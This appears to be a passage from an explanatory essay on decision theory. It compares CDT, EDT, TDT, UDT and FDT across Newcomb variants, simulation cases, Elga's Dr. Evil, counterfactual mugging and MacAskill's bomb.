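The simulated chooser's prospects are usually bleak, because the Predictor has no further use for her once she has chosen. Neal considers a chooser who cares only about herself and expects to be switched off if she is a simulation. Nothing she does as a simulation matters to her, so she should choose as if she were real. EDT then recommends one box and CDT recommends both, as in the original problem. Joe Carlsmith makes the same objection to the causal route in *Can you control the past* (2021). He writes that to such a simulation "the world is dust and ashes", while the real chooser, if she follows CDT, wants both boxes.

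Suppose the Predictor lets the simulated chooser live on and spend simulated money, which is worth as much to her as real money is to the real chooser. Her advantage from taking one box then depends on how the Predictor fills the simulated closed box. It might fix the contents before she chooses, or wait and fill the box only if she takes just that one. The table gives the expected gain from taking one box instead of two, for a chooser who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated.

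| What the simulated chooser wants and expects | Gain under CDT | Gain under TDT |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the real chooser to be rich | $499,500 | $999,000 |
| She cares only about herself and will be switched off | −$500 | $499,500 |
| She cares only about herself, and the contents of her closed box are fixed beforehand | −$1,000 | $499,000 |
| She cares only about herself, and her closed box is filled according to her choice | $499,000 | $999,000 |

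In the second row, a follower of CDT loses $1,000 by taking one box if she is real and loses nothing if she is simulated, so she takes both boxes unless she is certain that she is the simulation. In the third row, taking both boxes earns her an extra $1,000 whether she is real or simulated. A self-centred simulation has her own reason to take one box only in the last row.

In the second to fourth rows, the TDT figures average the effects of the two instances' shared answer on the two people the chooser might be. This averaging is an extra assumption, and it can change the advice. If the Predictor ran 1,000 simulations like the one in the third row, taking one box would gain the real chooser $999,000 but cost the simulated ones $1,000 each, or $1,000,000 in total. Someone who thought they were equally likely to be any of the 1,001 people would then take both boxes.

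A simulation may stand to lose its life rather than money. *Newcomb Variant* (lsusr, 2023) describes a chooser who has opened one of two boxes and found $100. The Predictor put $100 in each box only if it foresaw that she would then leave the second box shut. lsusr advises her to leave it shut, because only a simulated chooser could find the money and still open the second box. Opening it would end the simulation and kill her. One reader objected that the simulation is doomed whatever she does. Another pointed out that comparing her life with $100 requires putting a value on it. The threat of death gives a self-centred simulation a reason to leave the box shut only if doing so lets her live longer.

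### Is it natural to care about one's copy?

Neal defends the shared goal by arguing that a simulated chooser's thoughts are nearly identical to the real chooser's. She also can never be sure that she isn't the real chooser, so he thinks it would be "bizarre" for her to have no sympathy for the real one. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent, since it requires a special concern for "me" that does not extend to people who closely resemble me. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so by that standard I should not care about my future self either. Because all decisions affect the future, this kind of egoism would leave the egoist with no basis for making any decision.

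An egoist can answer that she cares about tomorrow's self because that person will develop from her and remember her, whereas the real chooser will never remember having been the simulation. On this view, resemblance is the wrong test. Carlsmith regards self-centred goals as perfectly consistent, and adds that anyone who objects to them is criticising what the agent wants. Decision theorists normally take an agent's wants as given and ask how she should pursue them.

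With Newcomb's prizes, however, the causal argument needs very little sympathy. Suppose the simulated chooser expects to be switched off and values each dollar the real chooser receives at *s* times a dollar of her own. With an even chance of being simulated, her expected gain from one box is

1/2 × *s* × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000.

This is positive if *s* is above 1/1,000, meaning that she cares about her near-double more than a thousandth as much as about herself. Neal's assumption is therefore easy to accept in this problem, but the causal route still fails for agents who don't care about their near-doubles at all.

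Carlsmith's main example is about two such agents. The authorities copy a deterministic program that wants money only for itself, and put the two programs in identical rooms. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. A follower of CDT takes the $1,000 even if it is unsure which program it is, because taking the money is better for it in either room. Two followers of CDT therefore get $1,000 each. Two followers of TDT send the money and get $1,000,000 each.

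Self-centred goals also cause problems for an agent who is about to be copied. In a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai imagines that one of the two resulting people will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other. Before the copying, an egoist with an even chance of becoming either person prefers the second option, which gives her 1 unit on average, against 0.5 for the first. Afterwards, the person with the choice prefers the first, since she gets 1 unit from it and nothing from the second. The egoist would therefore want to change her goals before she is copied.

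Wei Dai's post distinguishes three designs for a selfish agent:

- an agent that values certain perceptions of its own;
- an agent whose fixed goals contain a detailed description of the individual it is to benefit;
- an agent that starts by caring about everyone and stops caring about anyone who has not observed what it has.

Only the agent with the fixed description has no reason to rewrite herself. If the description refers to the person in the real room, her simulation also wants that person to be rich, and the causal argument works. But as Wei Dai notes, nobody is born with such a description in her brain, so this design does not explain human selfishness.

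### A simulation with different goals

The Predictor can also weaken the appeal to sympathy by changing what the simulated agent wants. Suppose it copies the chooser's decision method but makes the simulated agent love paperclips instead of money, and puts paperclips in the simulated boxes. If the chooser knows this, she can tell from her own desires that she is real. A follower of CDT then takes both boxes.

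The causal argument for taking one box still fails when neither agent knows which of them is real. Suppose one agent wants money, the other wants paperclips, and each knows only that one of them is a simulation that the Predictor used to forecast the other. If the money-lover is real, she gains the small prize by taking both boxes. If she is simulated, her choice decides whether the other agent gets a million paperclips, which are worthless to her. Causal reasoning therefore leads her to take both boxes, however likely she thinks it is that she is simulated, and the same is true of the paperclip-lover. If they instead follow TDT and their reasoning runs in parallel, both take one box, and the real one gets the large prize.

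Carlsmith accepts a similar conclusion about the two programs. In his version, they wear different-coloured hats, so each knows which it is. The authorities have also changed the copy's values, so that one program wants to build utopias and the other wants paperclips. He would still cooperate if their choices were correlated closely enough and the benefits of cooperating were large enough.

That condition is demanding for TDT. Strictly, agents with different goals don't run the same computation, because their goals are part of the program or its inputs. A follower of TDT has to argue that the difference doesn't affect the answer, just as the colour of the walls didn't affect Andy's answer. This is plausible if the large prize is a thousand times as good as the small one by each agent's own standards. If the simulated agent cares about nothing in the boxes, she might choose arbitrarily, and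 a Predictor that relied on her would predict poorly.

### The button game

In the problems so far, the simulations exist whatever the chooser does. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a blog post by a writer called pallas, describes a game in which her choice determines whether they exist. A woman, X, sits at a computer with two buttons. If she presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her, each of whom faces what looks like the same game. The copies' computers create nobody. All the players are identical egoists who care only about their own payoffs:

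| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A player at the computer doesn't know whether she is X or a copy. Whoever she is, she gets 0.1 more by pressing "sim", so a follower of CDT presses it. But all the players make the same choice. If they press "sim", there are 1,001 of them and their payoffs add up to 1 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 201, so a player who intends to press "sim" should expect the average, 201/1,001, or about 0.20. If X presses "not sim", she is the only player, so a player who intends to press "not sim" can be sure that she is X and will get 0.9.

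One reader compared this to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, as in the chewing-gum example. People who press "sim" do worse on average because nearly all of them are copies. But pressing "sim" creates the copies, whereas chewing gum does not give anyone the gene.

The best policy depends on whose payoff it is supposed to raise:

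| Payoff to be raised | All press "sim" | "Not sim" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known original's | 1 | 0.9 | "sim" |
| Everyone's, added together | 201 | 0.9 | "sim" |
| That of someone equally likely to be any player who exists | 0.20 | 0.9 | "not sim" |

The TDT rule doesn't pick a row. A reader who tried to extend TDT to this game asked "best outcome for whom?" but left the question open.

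Those who favour "sim" say that pressing it makes the player more pessimistic without making things worse for her. One of them compared creating the copies to erasing the strongest evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect a catastrophe less without making it less likely. Pallas supports them with a variant in which the copies run a year later. A player who presses "not sim" can be sure it is still this year, while one who presses "sim" should think it is probably next year. It would be strange to press "not sim" in order to make it an earlier year.

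The comparison with erased evidence is imperfect, since pressing "sim" also creates 1,000 people with low payoffs. In the original game that does them no harm, because a payoff of 0.2 is presumably better than never existing, so the case for "sim" is strong. It weakens if the copies suffer, as another reader suggested. Suppose each copy gets −100 for pressing "sim" and −100.1 for pressing "not sim". Every player still does 0.1 better by pressing "sim", and so does the known original. But if they all press it, 1,000 people suffer who would not otherwise exist. Anyone who gives the copies' welfare even slight weight and sees that all the players choose alike should press "not sim".

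Reversing the copies' original payoffs, so that they get 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim", makes a CDT follower's choice unstable. If she expects to press "sim", she is probably a copy and would rather press "not sim", but if she expects to press "not sim", she must be X and would rather press "sim". She can settle only on a probability of pressing "sim" that makes her equally likely to be X or a copy. For a thirder that probability is 1/1,000, which makes the expected number of copies one. For a halfer it is slightly more than 1/2.

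### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A threat can exploit the same uncertainty. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a message that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup. Dup lives in a replica of the base, has experiences indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's and is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise.

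Before the message arrived, Dr. Evil would have been indifferent to this plan, since he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. After reading the message, he can no longer be sure that he is the original. Elga argues that he should consider himself equally likely to be Dup or the original, and concludes that he ought to surrender.

The argument rests on a principle of indifference, under which a person should give equal probability to two positions in the *same* possible world if they are indistinguishable from the inside. The principle does not require anyone to take seriously the idea that the whole world is an illusion, because that concerns a different possible world. Elga defends it with a case in which researchers duplicate a man named Al overnight and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The result does not affect the duplication. When Al wakes, he should give heads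 a probability of 10%, and the same probability on the supposition that he is Al.

Elga's third claim is that Al should still assign heads a 10% probability if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga supports this with a version in which the researchers let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails. The man who wakes has learned nothing about the coin since the night before, so he should still give heads 10%. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be certain of heads however the coin had landed. Together, the three claims imply a probability of 5% for each of the two heads possibilities (he is Al or he is the duplicate) and 45% for each of the two tails possibilities, so the man should think it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate.

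Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) reply that the argument is circular, because Elga's treatment of the third experiment is justified only if one already accepts indifference. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles treat uncertainty as risk, assigning exact odds where a person may have no basis for any. These objections matter less for Dr. Evil's decision than for the general principle, because the threat can work without even odds. If he values destroying the Earth at 10, torture at −100, and surrender or good treatment at 0, he should surrender if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that he is Dup.

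The threat works only if Dr. Evil and Dup have self-centred goals. If both wanted only what was best for the man on the moon, neither would surrender, because Dup's torture would not matter to either of them. A shared goal lets a follower of CDT win the million in Newcomb's problem, and here it would protect Dr. Evil from blackmail. A reader of *Simulation argument meets decision theory* described how someone could adopt such a goal before being copied, by changing "I want to be king of the universe" into a wish that names a particular person.

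Elga considers a cruder defence, in which Dr. Evil fills his base with hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences and will be tortured if they *do* surrender. After reading the message, he would probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and he could respond with millions of brains. With the values above, he should refuse as long as he has at least as many brains as the Force has duplicates. Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion because he doesn't like to think that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

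Following TDT would not necessarily keep Dr. Evil from surrendering. If the Force would make the duplicate and carry out the threat whatever Dr. Evil was like, each man's choice would affect only himself, so it would not matter that the two men choose alike. A self-centred follower of TDT who thought he might be either man would then surrender for the same reason as a follower of CDT.

A policy of ignoring such threats helps if the Force can foresee it and threatens only people who are likely to give in. This is plausible, because the Force could test the message on its duplicate. Suppose it always threatens a man who would surrender, but threatens one who would refuse only with probability *t*, and then carries out the threat. If Dr. Evil adopts the policy, he gets 10, and with probability *t* the duplicate loses 100. Even if he counts the duplicate's suffering as his own, the policy has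 a positive expected value when *t* is below 10%. Its advantage comes from the cases in which the Force sends no message. Once he is reading one, he knows that the policy has failed to prevent the threat, and that he may be the duplicate who will be tortured for refusing.

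## When the agent has seen the result: from choosing an act to choosing a policy

Dr. Evil has already read the threat when he chooses. The chooser in Newcomb's problem would be in a similar position if she could see inside the closed box, because she would know what the Predictor had done. An agent in that position can treat all its instances alike and still do badly if it first rules out the situations in which its choice would have benefited it.

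### A full box in plain view

Drescher's *Good and Real* contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000, as before. The Predictor simulates the chooser facing a full large box, and puts $1,000,000 in the real large box only if the simulated chooser takes just the large box. The real chooser then comes in and sees whether the million is there.

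She can receive two inputs, a full box or an empty one, so she has four policies that do not involve randomising. The last column gives her expected payoff if the Predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Perfect Predictor | Wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
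| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $0 | $10,010 |

An agent who sees the million takes both boxes whether she follows CDT or EDT. In the ordinary problem, taking one box is evidence that the closed box contains the million. Here she can already see what the box contains, so her act gives her no further evidence. Both theories put her in the third row, where she sees the million only if the Predictor makes a mistake.

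The fourth row shows why the Predictor simulates only the choice made when the box is full. If it had promised to fill the box exactly when the chooser would end up taking only one box, it could not keep that promise to someone who takes both boxes on seeing it full and only one on seeing it empty.

Small changes to the Predictor's rule matter. In Yudkowsky's blog post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), Drescher's Predictor fills the box only if it expects the chooser to take one box whether she sees it full or empty. With a 1% error rate, the policy in the second row is then worth only $10,990. The best policy is to take one box whatever she sees, so if the Predictor errs and she finds the box empty, she must still leave the $1,000 and get nothing.

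TDT recommends taking only the one box even when the chooser can see the million in it. The box's contents still depend on the logical node, so she supposes that the box in front of her would be empty if she took both, and compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both.

TDT handles another case, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, in the same way. A selfish traveller is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at reading faces will take her to town only if she is going to pay him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. A follower of CDT would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver sees that she is lying when she promises to pay, and he leaves her to die. A follower of TDT pays, because whether she is in town depends on the decision she is now making.

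Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT gives "insane" recommendations in the transparent-box problem and in a case of blackmail. In the blackmail case, a person can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and FDT tells her not to pay. He argues that the million is already visible and the blackmailer has already acted, so in each case FDT's advice makes the agent worse off in the situation she is actually in.

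### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case in which the agent's policy hasn't even won her a million dollars. The Predictor tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. The Predictor is honest, and she will never meet it again.

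Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The advantage is robust. It would survive a biased coin as long as heads had more than a 1 in 101 chance, and with a fair coin the Predictor would need to be right only a little more than 50.5% of the time. But the woman knows that the coin landed tails. If she takes this into account before she compares her options, the $10,000 drops out of the sum, and she compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

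If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game only after the toss. He also stipulates that the coin was bound to land tails, even if physics implies many parallel branches of reality, so she cannot assume that a version of her in another branch is collecting the $10,000.

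One of Nesov's readers offered a more everyday version. A company sells $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and two tickets are left, one of them the winner. A woman is out, so her neighbour Bob buys one for her, and it loses. Most people would feel that she owes Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another reader pointed out that she has a continuing friendship with Bob. Bob also spent his own money on her behalf, while the Predictor has spent nothing.

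A symmetrical version of the game makes a better argument for paying. The Predictor asks the agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays on both sides gains $9,900 every time. One who takes the result into account first refuses every time, because the prize depends on what she would have done on the other side, and gets nothing. This shows that ignoring the other side of the coin can lose money, but it doesn't follow that she should pay in Nesov's version, where nobody receives the money she might have won.

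Sources differ on what TDT recommends in Nesov's game. Yudkowsky's 2009 list of unsolved problems uses stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,500 before the coin is tossed. He thought paying was the only answer an agent would not want to reprogram itself to change, but wrote, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but had no formal way to do so.

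The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that TDT's answer seems to be undefined, and adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the game is repeated. Even CDT recommends paying in the repeated game, since paying now would help the agent win later. One reply to *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010) was that TDT is underspecified. According to that reply, Nesov held that one could set TDT up by hand to pay, while others were sceptical. Another reader thought it would be odd for a *timeless* theory to stop winning because time had passed.

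The formula given earlier explains the disagreement. The result of the toss is part of K, the agent's background knowledge, and it is not downstream of the logical node because her decision doesn't affect how the coin lands. When she sets the node to "pay", the coin still shows tails and she loses $100, so an agent who follows TDT literally refuses. She would pay if the diagram were redrawn to keep the heads case among the outcomes she cares about, but that answer would come from the person who drew the diagram. The full-box case is different because the chooser's decision does affect what she sees.

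### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. As described earlier, the agent is a program, S, that receives an input, X, and must return an output, Y. It chooses Y as follows:

1. It represents the world as another program, P, that runs S somewhere inside it. If it is unsure what the world is like, it uses a list of such programs.
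2. It has preferences about how these programs run from beginning to end, which it expresses as a utility for each complete history.
3. For each possible Y, it estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. Some of them call S directly. Others call a different program that always gives the same output as S, and the agent's choice has consequences there too.
4. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

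None of these steps uses X to rule out a world. Some worlds neither run S on X nor otherwise depend on what S would return. They contribute the same amount to the total for every Y, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison without changing any probabilities.

Dai writes Nesov's game as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If S returns "pay" when told that the coin landed tails, the agent finishes with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", it finishes with $100 either way. The agent pays because paying averages $4,950 more, as calculated above. A few days later, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems.

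An updateless agent still uses evidence, as Dai's second example shows. Someone draws balls one by one from an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The agent's input is the list of balls drawn so far, and its best outputs are 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated its beliefs would give the same numbers. The two methods differ only when what the agent does after one observation affects its payoff in a world where it observes something else.

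In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein develop this into a general argument for choosing policies. They point out that an agent that chooses policies can act as if it had updated first whenever that is the best policy, while an agent that updates first cannot always act on the best policy.

One of their examples shows how much this can cost a follower of EDT. An investor believes that there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost her $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether the scandal has happened, and can predict her perfectly, asks her for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal and she won't. A follower of EDT who receives the request pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal.

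Her policy of paying costs $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, or $100.2 million on average. A policy of refusing costs $600,000 on average. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying cannot prevent a scandal, so in this case updating does harm only when combined with evidential reasoning.

Dai left two large gaps. He assumed the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the results of computations it has not run, but he didn't explain how to build one. He also didn't explain how to translate the agent's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

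### Choosing the whole mapping

In February 2010, Dai published a revision, often called UDT 1.1, to fix what he called a bug. In his example, the Predictor copies an agent and gives each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other, and they win a prize only if their choices differ.

Under the 2009 version, copy 1 asks what would happen if S returned A on input 1. The other copy runs the same program on a slightly different input. If copy 1 reasons from this similarity, it will expect the other copy to make the same choice, whether that is A or B. Both options then look equally bad, although the copies could easily win by choosing different options.

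Under the revised version, each copy sets its number aside and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs:

| On input 1 | On input 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | no prize |
| A | B | prize |
| B | A | prize |
| B | B | no prize |

The copy chooses the best mapping, then looks up its own number in it. Two mappings tie for best, but the copies run the same program, so they go through the list in the same order and settle on the same one. A comment on Dai's 2009 post had already made a similar suggestion, that the agent should return what its creator would have written for that input in an enormous table of the best responses.

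As some readers pointed out, the 2009 version could also win if its mathematical intuition correctly predicted what the other copy would do. But whoever designed that intuition would already have had to solve the coordination problem, which the revision solves in the decision procedure itself.

An agent can use the same procedure to work out when to follow different rules in simulation and in reality. If it has a sign of whether it is real that meets the 1,000-to-1 condition worked out earlier, it will arrive at the policy "one box on 'simulated', both on 'real'", just as the copies arrive at "A on 1, B on 2".

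An agent that chooses policies still needs the logical node. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has studied a rich program's code and can release a computer virus. The virus will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. Under CDT, the program pays once the virus is out. If the program chooses a policy before the blackmailer makes his forecast, and its policy is a cause of that forecast, it will choose to refuse, and he will not release the virus.

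But suppose he bases the forecast on a copy of the program's *original* code. The running program cannot now causally affect that copy, so a causal comparison of policies again favours paying. To avoid the blackmail, the program has to recognise that the copy will reach the same conclusion as it does. UDT therefore combines the choice of policies with Yudkowsky's idea that a decision fixes the output of a computation wherever it runs.

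### Seeing the result inside a simulation

Soares and Fallenstein remark that an agent who refuses the blackmailer acts *as if* she can't tell whether she has really seen the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's forecast. When the Predictor makes its forecast by simulation, the agent may really be unable to tell. She can then update on everything she learns and still have a reason to pay, because she hasn't learned that the result she sees is real.

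In Nesov's game, the Predictor needs to know what the woman would do after tails. If the coin lands heads, the Predictor can find out by simulating her and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. A woman who hears "tails" is therefore either real, in which case the coin landed tails, or simulated, in which case it landed heads. These cases were equally likely before the toss, and they remain so after she hears "tails", because she would hear it in both. If she follows CDT and wants the real woman to be rich, her expected gain from paying is 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100, or $4,950, which equals the value of the policy of paying.

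The same reasoning applies to transparent boxes. The simulated chooser always sees a full box, so seeing one does not prove that there is a real million dollars. If the Predictor is perfect, someone who is going to take both boxes could see a full box only in the simulation. Someone who is going to take one box sees a full box both in the simulation and in reality, and should think it equally likely that she is simulated or real. Taking one box this time gains $1,000,000 for the real counterpart of the person who was going to take both, and has an expected gain of about $499,000 for the person who was going to take one. A follower of CDT who cares about the real chooser's money therefore takes one box in either case.

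This defence of paying depends on the agent doubting the Predictor's announcement, since "the coin landed tails" is false when the simulation hears it. Nesov stipulates that the facts are as the Predictor states them. If the agent takes this to cover her own situation, she knows that she is real, and the argument gives her no reason to pay, although she should still pay according to UDT.

Even where the doubt is justified, it can't fully replace choosing a policy. Suppose a stingier Predictor asks for $101 after tails and offers $100 after heads. After heads, it runs two simulations and pays only if both agree to pay. The policy of paying loses 50 cents on average, so UDT refuses. But suppose a follower of CDT uses thirding and expects all her instances to pay. She gives probability 2/3 to being one of the simulations, and calculates that paying on this occasion gains 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101,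 or $33. She therefore pays, as do all her other instances. Refusing would also have been stable, but her reasoning doesn't lead her to it.

### Which worlds should still count?

Critics of UDT can also ask why an agent should keep using beliefs she held before learning what she now knows. Nesov's readers pressed this point with a rival predictor they named No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* to pay in Nesov's game, without asking them anything or offering them a choice. Suppose the agent originally had a probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting the ordinary Predictor. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

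When the ordinary Predictor appears and asks for $100, the agent learns that she has not met No-mega. If she updated on this, she would ignore No-mega from then on. Under UDT, she still takes No-mega into account, because what she does now determines whether it would have paid her. Several readers replied that nobody has reason to expect a No-mega, which usually seems right. But in replying this way, they concede that whether she should pay depends on how likely she once thought she was to meet beings she has not met. Two followers of UDT with the same evidence and goals could therefore disagree about whether to pay if they started with different priors.

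One reader raised the stakes by imagining a Predictor that asks the agent to murder fifteen people because the Predictor would have revealed something of enormous value had the coin landed differently. A common answer was that anyone who seems to be in this position has more likely gone insane. That is a sensible conclusion for a person to draw, but it changes the example instead of answering the question. Under UDT, an agent who is sure of the facts and judged the gamble worthwhile in advance has to carry out the murders.

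### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill (2019) devised a case in which the agent's life is at stake. She must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is safe but costs her $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and put nothing there if it expected her to take Left. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will benefit from her decision or learn from it.

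FDT tells her to take Left, but this depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, she would have taken Left, as anyone would, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and FDT agrees with common sense. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

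In that version, an agent whose policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb pays $100 almost every time. An agent whose policy is to take Left finds no bomb and pays nothing, except that once in 10²⁴ times she burns to death. If she values her life at $10 million, the expected cost of that risk is far less than a trillionth of a cent. She would need to value her life at more than $10²⁶ to prefer the policy of taking Right.

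MacAskill objects that FDT violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his principle that an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. The agent in front of the bomb can see that Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory*, also treats the case as decisive.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) replies by emphasising that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tries to refute MacAskill's charge that the theory's advice is bizarre. A common analogy compares the agent to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. She can regret the outcome without thinking that she bet badly. But a gambler who has lost usually has no choice left, whereas this agent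 can still take Right.

The possibility that she is simulated gives her a more direct reason to take Left. If her policy is to take Left, every simulated instance of her sees a bomb, but only one real instance in 10²⁴ does. So when she sees a bomb, she should be almost certain that she is simulated and that taking Left will save the real woman $100. She is not certain what situation she is in, so Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply.

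That argument works only for someone who was already going to take Left. If her policy is to take Right, the real room contains a bomb almost every time, and she should think it equally likely that she is real or simulated. Taking Left would then give her an even chance of saving someone $100 and an even chance of burning to death. A follower of CDT with these self-locating beliefs could settle on either policy, and she will stay with Right if she starts out inclined towards it. A simulated agent who cares only about herself also has good reason to take Right, since she might feel the simulated fire.

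MacAskill's supporters can also stipulate that the agent *knows* that she is real. Burning then saves nobody any money. How FDT should respond depends on how she knows. If she has evidence that the simulated agent lacked, that evidence is an extra input to her decision. Her best policy when she sees a bomb is then to take Left if she lacks the evidence and Right if she has it. The predictor sees only what she does without the evidence, so she almost never meets a bomb, and she survives if she does. If the simulated agent was equally convinced that she was real, their conviction is not knowledge, and neither of them has a reason to change policy.

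The disagreement is therefore sharpest when the predictor forecasts what she would do *if she saw a bomb and knew that she was real*, without creating anyone who is in doubt. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* presents this version of the case, with hours of cleaning up glitter in place of the $100. FDT still recommends the bomb, but the agent can no longer argue that she is probably a simulation, only that the policy was worth adopting before she saw the bomb. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will think that this argument no longer applies. But by the same principle, she should also take both transparent boxes, refuse Nesov's Predictor, and not pay the driver once she has reached town. Anyone who rejects FDT because of the bomb has to accept those losses too, or explain why the cases differ.

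### What supporters now concede

The post on commitment gives up the claim that taking the bomb is rational at the moment of choice. It proposes using decision theory to judge which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" to judge which future choices a person would do well to bind herself to, however irrational they will later seem. An agent who resolves now to honor any commitment she would have wanted to make will behave just as FDT recommends. On this account, she takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. The post admits that whether a real person could keep such a resolution with her life at stake is an empirical question.

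This view is close to that of CDT defenders who think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to actually take just one. It makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it means giving up the original claim that FDT identifies the rational act.

Dai has become less confident in UDT, and says in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) that he is unsure whether it "is even on the right track". At first it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem, Nesov's game and cooperation between copies. He now thinks its main achievement may have been to uncover new problems, and lists seven he considers unsolved.

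Two of the seven concern what an updateless agent should want and what she should disregard. UDT assumes that agents have goals about whole worlds, which excludes the self-centred goals discussed earlier that humans seem to have. UDT therefore doesn't describe a woman who cares about *this* person in front of *this* bomb. It is also unclear how much of what she knows the agent should set aside. If the Predictor had used a digit of pi instead of a coin, she would have to evaluate her policy as if she had not yet worked out the digit. Dai writes that nobody has made the most obvious version of this idea work.

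Another of his problems extends the programming contest described earlier to a whole population. In it, a few CDT agents that nobody can identify earn more than the TDT or UDT agents around them. A CDT agent in that population has no evident reason to switch, which weakens the claim that any sensible agent would choose to become updateless.

Some researchers are more optimistic. One argued in reply to Dai that later work on learning agents supports most of UDT's recommendations, even if none of the early attempts to formalise the theory was correct. Dai was not persuaded and still regarded most of the problems as "wide open". Another researcher, who was helping to formalise a version of UDT that also sets aside mathematical knowledge, replied that they had run into several of the problems on Dai's list.

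## Predictors that do not run a copy: what counts as the same decision

Whether an agent compares acts or whole policies, she has to know which events depend on her decision. These are easy to identify if the Predictor runs an exact copy of her, since the copy goes through the same reasoning. But a Predictor could also prove what she will do, consult a rough model of her, or look up how similar people have chosen. Its forecasts might be very accurate even if it never reproduced her reasoning.

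### Shortcuts and rough models

Yudkowsky approaches this in *Timeless Decision Theory* with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 as a punishment at school. Gauss saw at once that the total was 5,050, the same total he would have reached by adding the numbers one by one, as his teacher intended. A fast computation can therefore give the same result as a slow one. Similarly, if a Predictor can prove that some part of Andy's thinking never affects his choice, it can skip that part and still forecast the choice correctly.

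Two statements that imply each other have the same probability, so a single node in the diagram can stand for both. If the Predictor's shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's computation, the two share a logical node, just as Andy and an exact copy do.

A reliable forecast that is sometimes wrong can't share Andy's logical node, so Yudkowsky gives it a separate node, with an arrow from Andy's. If the forecast is equally accurate whichever choice Andy's computation outputs, his expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, so he takes one box if the accuracy is above 0.5005.

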